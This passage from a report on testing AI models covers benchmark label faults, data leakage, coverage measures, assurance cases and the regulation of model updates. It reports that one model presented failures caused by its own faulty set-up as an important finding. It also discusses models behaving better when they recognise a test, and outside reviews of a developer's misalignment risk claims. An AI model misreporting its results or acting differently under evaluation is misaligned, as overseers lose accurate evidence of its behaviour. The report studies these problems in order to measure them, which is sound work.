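To create SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software-repair tasks used in several studies above, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks in 2024 to remove faulty ones. Three engineers reviewed each task. A repair passes if it satisfies unit tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and the review found serious faults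 in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faults are most likely. That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set. The true share of faulty tasks in the full set could be higher, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks.

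OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

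The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but even the lower count of faults leaves only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 passes came from broken ones. Some of these broken tasks probably had tests weak enough for an incomplete repair to pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

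Mathematics benchmarks have similar faults. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written by expert mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the set in total. Exact matching also causes faults like the one in CORE-Bench. Stanford University (2025) describes another benchmark that marked "$5.00" wrong because the stored answer was "$5".

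A few label errors matter little when a model is often wrong, but they can determine which of two very accurate versions scores higher. Suppose 20 cases in a suite of 1,000 have wrong labels. On these cases, the harness rejects the correct answer and accepts only the wrong one stored as the label. If the new version gives that wrong answer on ten of them, perhaps because the mistake is common or the answer key was in its training data, it gets credit for ten wrong answers.

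| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right on the 980 sound cases | 970 | 960 |
| Marked right on the 20 mislabeled cases | 0 | 10 |
| Score | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| True accuracy | 99.0% | 97.0% |

The model now makes three times as many mistakes, and the score has not moved.

Label errors can also make an improvement look like a regression. Suppose both versions get the same 970 correctly labeled cases right, but this time the old version gives the incorrect stored answer on ten of the 20 mislabeled cases, while the new version answers all 20 correctly. The score falls from 98.0% to 97.0%. All ten changed cases count as negative flips, so the exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.2%, and a release gate could block the better version.

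When failures become rare, a team can read all of them and correct the labels. But reviewing only the failures fixes the errors that lower the score and misses the weak checks that raise it by passing wrong answers. The team should therefore also read a random sample of passes, then rescore both model versions' stored answers with the corrected labels.

### Coverage of a model's behavior

Correct labels do not help with behavior that no test case exercises. In ordinary software, engineers look for such gaps by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. This is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, one random input ran all the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons, the network's individual computing units. They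 proposed a different measure:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test) / (all neurons).

The idea is that neurons respond to features of the input, so neurons that no test activates may point to untested behavior. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars and has neurons for "nose" and "red". It might mistake a clown for a car, but a tester would discover this only with a picture that activates both neurons.

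The *DeepXplore* tool alters inputs to activate more neurons and to make several similar models disagree. A disagreement suggests that at least one model is wrong, so nobody has to label the new inputs. In one example, darkening a picture of a road made a driving model steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. The tool found thousands of errors, but the search for disagreements could have found them, so they do not show that activating more neurons finds faults. Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone might not reveal many errors.

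Later experiments tested coverage more directly. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared the coverage of test sets with their share of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the model. Five coverage measures showed no moderate or strong positive correlation with that share. For a sixth, tried on 200 test sets of 1,000 images, the correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs. Adversarial inputs are an imperfect stand-in for ordinary faults, but *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by counting faults. One well-known measure, which compares the neurons' response to a test with their response to training data, correlated positively with faults in only three of 30 set-ups.

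*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) suggests why the analogy with code fails. Coverage divides the possible inputs into regions and treats one test per region as informative, which works if the inputs in a region tend to succeed or fail together. In neural networks, adversarial inputs occur throughout the regions, so success on one input is little evidence of success on others in its region.

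More elaborate measures have created new problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading measure from 2023 that uses the variance of neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did. The measure's designers proposed updating the value only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

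Testers can measure coverage of inputs instead of neurons. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, input domain coverage, which uses a second network to summarize each input as a few features and then counts the combinations of features that the tests include. This measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

The customer-service company, which cannot see its rented model's neurons, could apply the same idea by hand. If it has five languages, eight types of request and three types of customer, there are 120 combinations. Forty well-chosen cases can include every pair of values, such as a Portuguese request about a late parcel. Checking the suite against the list of pairs shows which ones have no cases, though one case per pair is far too few to measure accuracy. The company also has to choose the categories, and the CheckList method and reviews of past failures can help it find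 ones it has overlooked.

### Leakage and reuse

A model trained on a test's answers may score well without being able to solve similar problems. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public software projects, which many companies also use as training data. To check for this problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. It used judge models to check the replies for details that the questions had not revealed. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description. In one example, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID.

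GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced this parameter. The audit shows that leakage occurred, and the leakage probably helped on some tasks, but the audit does not show how many points it added to any model's score.

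A company can leak its own suite by fine-tuning a new version on support logs that contain the test cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases leak in this way, and the new version gets 98% of them right. On the other 800, its accuracy is 75%, compared with 80% for the old version. The new version then scores

0.20 × 98% + 0.80 × 75% = 79.6%,

and a five-point loss looks like a loss of 0.4 points.

Repeated tuning against one test suite inflates scores even if no test case enters the training data. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts that would serve customers equally well, and any two of them get different pass-or-fail verdicts on 6.2% of the suite's 1,000 cases. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about one percentage point above their average. If the engineer adopts that prompt and tunes again on the same cases, the false gains add up without any improvement for customers.

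Teams usually guard against tuning a model to its test by tuning on one set of cases and using a separate, private set for release decisions. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 remaining FrontierMath problems and normally reports scores on the others. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset, so the set is not equally private for all developers. Private sets also become less reliable with use, since choosing among versions by their private scores is another form of tuning. A team should use such a set rarely and record each use.

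OpenAI recommends putting published benchmarks behind a password and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find the benchmark in training data and remove it. New test material reduces leakage but may not eliminate it. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of leakage, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

Test cases written after a model was trained cannot have leaked into its training data, so a team can use them to check the older cases. Suppose a new version scores 92% on the old suite and 84% on 300 fresh cases. The fresh cases may just be harder. To find out, the team can run an earlier version that predates both sets and was never tuned on either. If that version scores about the same on both, leakage or excessive tuning is the more likely explanation for the new version's lower score on the fresh cases.

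Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar check with the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. The game is nearly ten years old, so models have learned a lot about it from their training data. For this reason, researchers also tested models on its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so these figures do not measure how much prior knowledge helped, but they suggest that the models did not succeed through prior knowledge alone.

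### What a score is evidence for

Even a private suite with perfect labels may measure something other than what the team cares about. Suppose the customer-service company wants to know whether the model solves customers' problems, but its suite checks whether it closes the ticket. A version that closes tickets before solving the problem would score well. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability or quality the tester wants to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly.

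*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet this requirement. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
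| Used at least some artificial tasks | 40.7% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

A definition did not always settle what a benchmark measured, because 47.8% of the definitions given were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness".

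The choice of cases can also undermine a claim. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required a structured output format such as JSON, so formatting errors can be counted as wrong answers, as happened with GPT-4's code in 2023. If the product needs that format, the team should test it separately.

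The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.52). The review covers academic papers up to 2024, not companies' private test suites. The behavior a company wants to test, such as "handles refund requests according to our policy", is much easier to define than "reasoning".

The company can also compare its test scores with what customers do. During each gradual rollout, it could check whether fewer customers contact it again about the same problem after using the higher-scoring version. One release would prove little, but if higher-scoring versions repeatedly failed to reduce repeat contacts, the company would have good reason to change the test suite.

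### Whether scores predict real work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so even the highest scores on the index did not mean a model could do this work unaided.

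*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains, in its account of an earlier round that October, that the score is the share of items met on the checklist Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because it may have met the easier items and a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

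The October round had 11 tasks, including graphic design and short research reports, and each model got one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although Mantell and Stewart put Astra three points ahead on the index.

A model can lead on an index overall while trailing in one of the areas it covers. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier calculation of the index put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering.

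A small set of tasks gives only a rough ranking of models. Suppose the gap between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 11 tasks, the 95% interval around the average gap is about ±13 points, so a 15-point lead would be significant. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the interval would be about ±20 points, and the same lead would not be significant. A model that fails all 11 tasks could still have a success rate as high as 24% on similar work.

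Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That makes sense for tracking what models still cannot do, but the failure rate on the remaining tasks overstates how often models would fail across all of Epoch's work.

An overall ranking also depends on which fields the tasks come from. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly on software engineering, so the ranking could mislead a company that wants a coding agent. The ranking is also weak evidence about customer service, which was not one of the fields tested.

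Small sets of realistic tasks are more useful for discovering kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are. One example is enough to show that a model can mistake a result of its own faulty set-up for a discovery. A team can then write many similar cases and measure how often the model makes this mistake.

### Models that recognize tests

A test result applies to live use only if the model responds to a test request as it would to the same request from a customer. Language models can detect signs of a test in the input, which may change their behavior. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2's reasoning in the "edit_only" task included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior". The model then worked on a feature that the task description had not explicitly requested. The expectation of a test may have influenced that choice, but the model also recalled the feature from the software's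 release notes. A single example cannot separate the two influences or show how common such behavior is.

A model whose training included many test-like tasks may have learned to be more careful when it sees similar wording, even without any intent to deceive. Neither a larger suite nor a null test would reveal the difference between its behavior under test and in use, because all the requests would still look like tests. If every version improved by the same amount under test, comparisons between versions would remain fair. But if a new version recognizes tests more often than the old one, its extra care on the suite could keep regression testing from detecting a loss that customers experience.

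A team can look for the effect with a metamorphic relation. It writes each request in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer named "Test User 1" with no past orders, and one with realistic details. The correct action is the same for both. Suppose the customer-service model verifies the customer's identity in 490 of 500 test-like requests but only 455 of the 500 realistic ones. If 40 pairs pass only in the test-like form and five pass only in the realistic form, the difference is far too large to be chance. The company should treat the lower figure, 91%, as the better estimate for live use. This method detects only the effects of signs the team thought to vary.

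To give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, a team can replay real requests, replacing personal details with equally realistic ones, and put plausible data in any simulated tools. The team can also have people grade a random sample of live conversations by the same rules as the test suite. If accuracy is lower in live use than on the suite, even after adjusting for the mix of requests, one possible cause is that the model recognizes tests. Live requests may also be harder in ways that the categories used for the adjustment miss.

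Reading the model's reasoning for mentions of tests takes little effort and can reveal cases such as GPT-5.2's. Finding none is weak evidence that the model did not respond to signs of a test, because it can respond to them without writing about them.

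## How test results are used in standards, regulation and assurance cases

A company often has to show its test results to people who did not run the tests. A client may ask to see them before connecting a customer-service model to its payment system, and a regulator may ask to see them before hospitals can use an updated diagnostic model. The client and the regulator then have to decide how much the results prove about a system they know less well than its builders do.

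### Testing, verification, validation, audit and assurance

*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats testing as one method of evaluation. A test measures a stated characteristic by a fixed, repeatable procedure. Running the customer-service suite is therefore a test, while interviewing the staff who work with the model is an evaluation but not a test.

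Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Suppose the specification requires the model to pass every refund above $100 to staff. Tests showing that it does so help to verify the model. But if customers then wait three days for a $110 refund, the model fails validation because the specification was wrong.

A company that pays to use another company's model can't leave validation to the provider. NIST points out that developers rarely know how other businesses will use their model, while users know their own requirements but lack the developer's technical insight.

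An audit is an independent, documented check of evidence against stated criteria. An auditor might confirm that a company set its equivalence bound before running the test, and that the version it tested is the one it shipped. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about the system is true. A company can pass an audit and still provide little assurance, for example if it followed a weak test plan.

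Test results rarely show conclusively whether a system meets a requirement. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is generally not achievable for large models, according to NIST, so evaluators often have to rely on probabilities. Results also go out of date as the system's surroundings change.

### An assurance case for one refund rule

An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. The method comes from hazardous industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators write safety cases to persuade a regulator that a plant is safe enough to run. The customer-service company could write the following fragment for its $100 refund limit.

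| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When customers request a refund above $100, the new version pays it without staff approval at most 1% of the time. |
| Argument | The test requests resemble real ones, and the harness checks the payment database, so the failure rate in the tests is a fair guide to the rate in use. |
| Test evidence | The new version made no unapproved payment in 300 independent test requests for more than $100. |
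| Assumptions | Customers will keep asking in similar ways. The model is no more careful under test than in use. The provider has not changed the rented model. |
| Event that reopens the case | Any change to the deployed system, or one confirmed unapproved payment above $100. |

The evidence is just strong enough for the claim. If the true failure rate were 1%, all 300 requests would pass only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The regression suite alone would not have been enough. If only 40 of its 1,000 cases ask for more than $100, passing all 40 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7% on such requests.

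Applying the test results to real customers relies on assumptions, some of which the company can check. It can monitor customers' requests for changes, and compare responses to pairs of test-like and realistic requests to see whether the model behaves differently under test. It can also seed a fault by deleting the refund limit from the prompt, to see whether the test harness detects violations of that limit.

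The assurance case could be much easier to defend if the payment software rejected any refund above $100 that lacked an approval code. Engineers could then verify the limit by testing that short program, whatever the model does. The case would depend on the program and on who can issue the codes.

An elaborate case can also be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the project to look for evidence against each claim in the case.

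### What a passed regression suite leaves unproved

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine learning, and published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Each of the method's six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. The last column shows how much a passed regression suite would contribute.

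| AMLAS stage | What the developer must justify | Contribution of a passed suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Which of the whole system's hazards the model could contribute to | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | That a model meeting its requirements would control those hazards | None |
| 3. Data management | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Little, because the suite's own cases need the same justification |
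| 4. Model learning | That the developer chose and trained the model soundly | Some, if the developer used it to compare candidates |
| 5. Model verification | That the model meets its requirements on data kept out of its development | Most of the evidence, if nobody trained or tuned the model on the cases |
| 6. Model deployment | That the model works inside the full system and that someone watches for broken assumptions | Some, if the tests run through the product's own prompt and software |

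The first two stages require people to think about what could go wrong. They might realize that the customer-service model could reveal one customer's address to another. The test suite may have no cases for this hazard, and they could not tell that from a perfect score.

Even at the fifth stage, a regression test can show only that the new version is not much worse than the old one. This is useful if the company has already shown that the old version was acceptable. If both versions make the same unapproved payments, there are no negative flips and the new version passes. An assurance case therefore needs absolute limits as well as comparisons.

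AMLAS was designed for models that a developer trains on labeled examples and then freezes. A company that uses another company's language model usually can't inspect the training data or justify the training method, so it can offer little evidence for stages 3 and 4. It has to compensate with more verification, closer monitoring and tighter limits on what the model can do. The risk-based test framework for regulated software, described earlier, helps with part of this by matching tests to kinds of risk.

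### The NIST drafts

Shared guidance could save each company from inventing its own method for testing AI, but NIST's guidance is all voluntary, and much of it is recent and in draft.

AI 800-2, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is the document closest to the work of a regression-testing team. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST released an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. The agency says automated benchmarks are common and particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

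A broader draft followed in August. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces AI 200-2, a method for designing an evaluation around an organization's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The comment period for this initial draft closed on October 6. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages, which the customer-service company could apply as follows:

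1. Articulate and organize. The company decides what it needs to know, such as whether the new version solves more problems without paying improper refunds.
2. Define and construct. It chooses measurements, such as repeat contacts and unapproved payments, and builds tests that produce them.
3. Apply and measure. It runs the tests, including the regression suite.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It works out what the results justify and what remains uncertain.

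In the draft's vocabulary, the tests are "Events" and "Tools", and they produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. A regression suite is used mainly in the third stage. Its construct validity, meaning whether it measures the right thing, depends on decisions made in the first two stages.

NIST also plans to write a complete proposal for a formal standard on AI testing, which it calls a zero draft, and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. If ISO and IEC take it up, their members will negotiate the final text, and NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor. The standard would define terms and help organizations choose methods, but it would not prescribe particular tests, because NIST considers the field too unsettled.

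NIST's testing document has progressed slowly. NIST collected comments on the outline until September 2025 and still listed the document as a draft outline in July 2026, by which time its companion on documentation had reached a full public draft. According to NIST, the people it consulted want standards quickly but also want contributions from many kinds of experts and organizations, which takes time.

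NIST published a more specialized draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), on November 24, 2026, and is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the extent to which access to an AI system increases what people can do. A suite of stored test cases cannot measure this by itself, so evaluators usually compare people who have the system with people who don't.

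### International standards and blind tests

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) extends a general series on software testing to AI-based systems and covers the oracle problem and metamorphic relations. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119, a newer series on testing AI, is a 2025 technical specification that explains how to apply the general testing standards to AI systems. A technical specification requires less agreement among members than a full international standard, which makes it suitable for a subject that is still changing. Neither document sets a score that a customer-service model must reach.

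Government institutes are also trying to align their methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build new evaluations or interpret results. It also leaves out agents and refers readers to other work on them, including AI 800-2 and the reliability metrics of Rabanser and colleagues. These gaps matter to a company whose agent issues refunds, because it has to build its own tests and interpret the results.

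NIST runs tests as well as issuing guidance. It started its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program in July 2026. According to the program's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in a closed environment. Developers therefore cannot train on the test data, which removes a main source of the leakage found in SWE-bench Verified. NIST will publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

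NIST's testbed program for evaluating AI models began with three tests and results from one model. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). It will initially test large vision-language models, which process images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

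Blind data make comparisons between models fairer, but they cannot replace a company's own tests. The customer-service company deploys a model with its own prompt, tools and refund policy, and it would learn almost nothing about that combination from the model's genomics score. Like any private test set, a blind test would also become less reliable if developers could submit models often.

### Plans that approve an update in advance

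Companies would delay improvements to their AI products if regulators required a new approval for every update, but if no updates needed approval, an approved product could gradually become a different one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and the plan has three parts:

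- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data, the methods and the acceptance criteria
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorizes a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the modified device passes the agreed tests. The manufacturer and the FDA therefore settle the rules for releasing a change before anyone has seen the test results. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

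Suppose a manufacturer's model looks for bleeding in brain scans, and the plan allows yearly retraining. To pass, the new model must find enough bleeds that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is above 90%. The result depends on the sample size, as it does with *AgentAssay*'s verdicts. A model that finds 94% of bleeds would pass if it were tested on 500 bleeds, but not if it were tested on 100.

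The plan also needs to use the model that the FDA originally authorized as the baseline for every new model, so that small losses in performance don't build up over several updates.

Retesting also gives an unacceptable model more chances to pass by luck. A sound protocol therefore limits the number of attempts, records failures and periodically introduces fresh test data.

Passing these tests does not show how the device will perform after release, when patients and scanners may differ from those in the test data. Detecting any resulting change in performance would require the regular statistical monitoring that Dolin and colleagues recommend for medical AI.

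### Updates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main testing duties on providers of high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A model that answers questions about parcels and issues refunds would probably not be high-risk, though its provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

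Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 72, they must also collect and analyze data on performance after release.

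The Act does not set a numerical threshold for an appropriate level of accuracy. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that give more detail, and a provider that follows the officially recognized ones is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Until those standards are complete, a provider has to justify its own thresholds, much as it would in an assurance case.

An update to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, if the update is a "substantial modification". An update is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Like the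 FDA's plans, this rule gives companies a reason to decide early what they may change and how they will test it.

Passing a regression suite can help show that an unplanned update has not affected compliance, but only for the requirements the suite tests. For example, a suite that does not separate results by age could miss a hiring model's loss of accuracy for older applicants. A company that rents a model cannot plan for changes its supplier makes without notice, so it would need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees warning of changes, along with outside checks that detect them.

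The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The missing technical standards were a main reason for the delay.

Duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, started earlier, on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Those evaluations cover the general model, so a business that builds a product on it still has to test its own version.

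### Outside reviewers and a safety claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a public example of a safety argument built from explicit claims. One section, on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), bases its argument on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behavior across many situations.

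Anthropic supports that third claim with its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Test results on the current models are one part of this argument. Anthropic also lists limitations, including the possibility that its models recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

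As with the correlated tests discussed earlier, these lines of evidence strengthen each other only if they can fail independently. A model that recognized every test as a test could undermine several of them at once.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

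The reviewers' doubt about detection concerns the same problem as low power in a regression test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment concludes "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A conclusion of "low" then reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to 8.6%. To support a safety claim, an assessment must be likely to give a different answer when the claim is false. One way to measure that likelihood is to run the assessment on positive controls, such as models that researchers deliberately misalign.

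Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic checked the review before publication and could have vetoed or redacted it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the checks.

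METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same evidence can therefore support a broad claim about safety but leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a specific threshold.

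Greater access did not let the public check METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

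Outside review can also improve an argument before readers rely on it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them. Improving the argument is useful even when the reviewer agrees with the conclusion, because the next assessment will probably reuse the argument for a more capable model.

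### The dispute over common standards

Supporters of common standards want results that outsiders can compare and enforce. If one supplier reports pass@3 and another reports pass^3, or each chooses its own equivalence bound, a customer cannot tell which product is more reliable. A shared vocabulary alone would help, and NIST lists agreement on concepts and terminology among the aims of AI standards because compatible evaluation methods depend on it. Standards also give an auditor something to check a company against. In a comment on the planned testing standard, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued that voluntary standards can hold companies accountable while leaving room for rapid technical change.

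Critics worry that companies will learn to meet the standard without finding out whether their systems work. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, has seen organizations become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. The AI 200-2 draft itself warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The framework has no standard list of tests, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all testing.

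The history of SWE-bench Verified supports the critics' concern about fixed tests. It was commonly used to measure coding models until leaked answers and faulty checks made its scores hard to interpret. If a regulation had required a particular score on it, changing that regulation would have taken far longer than it took OpenAI to change its recommendation.

Flexibility also has a drawback, because a company that designs its own evaluation can choose measurements on which its product does well, and a customer may not notice what it left out. Marks suggests that readers of an evaluation ask what the company wanted to learn, why it chose its measurements, what limited the results and what it did not test. Those are good questions, but a customer comparing ten suppliers might get ten sets of answers with nothing in common.

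The two sides disagree less about how to report results than about which tests to require. A standard could require every company to report the exact version tested, the number of independent cases, the confidence interval, the bound it set in advance and the date, while letting each choose cases that suit its product. These rules would stay useful after a particular benchmark stopped being informative. They would also have shown that the claims about compressed models that Singh audited were weak. Minimum pass marks make more sense for narrow failures that regulators can define precisely, such as a medical device missing a known condition.

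There is little evidence on whether standards of either kind make AI systems more reliable. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a report by Julia Lane, who found that developers of AI standards often have no formal way to measure adoption or assess whether a standard builds trust or encourages innovation. Lane proposes setting out in advance how a standard should produce its benefits, then collecting feedback to see whether it does. For a testing standard, one check would be whether companies that adopt it release fewer regressions than similar companies that don't.
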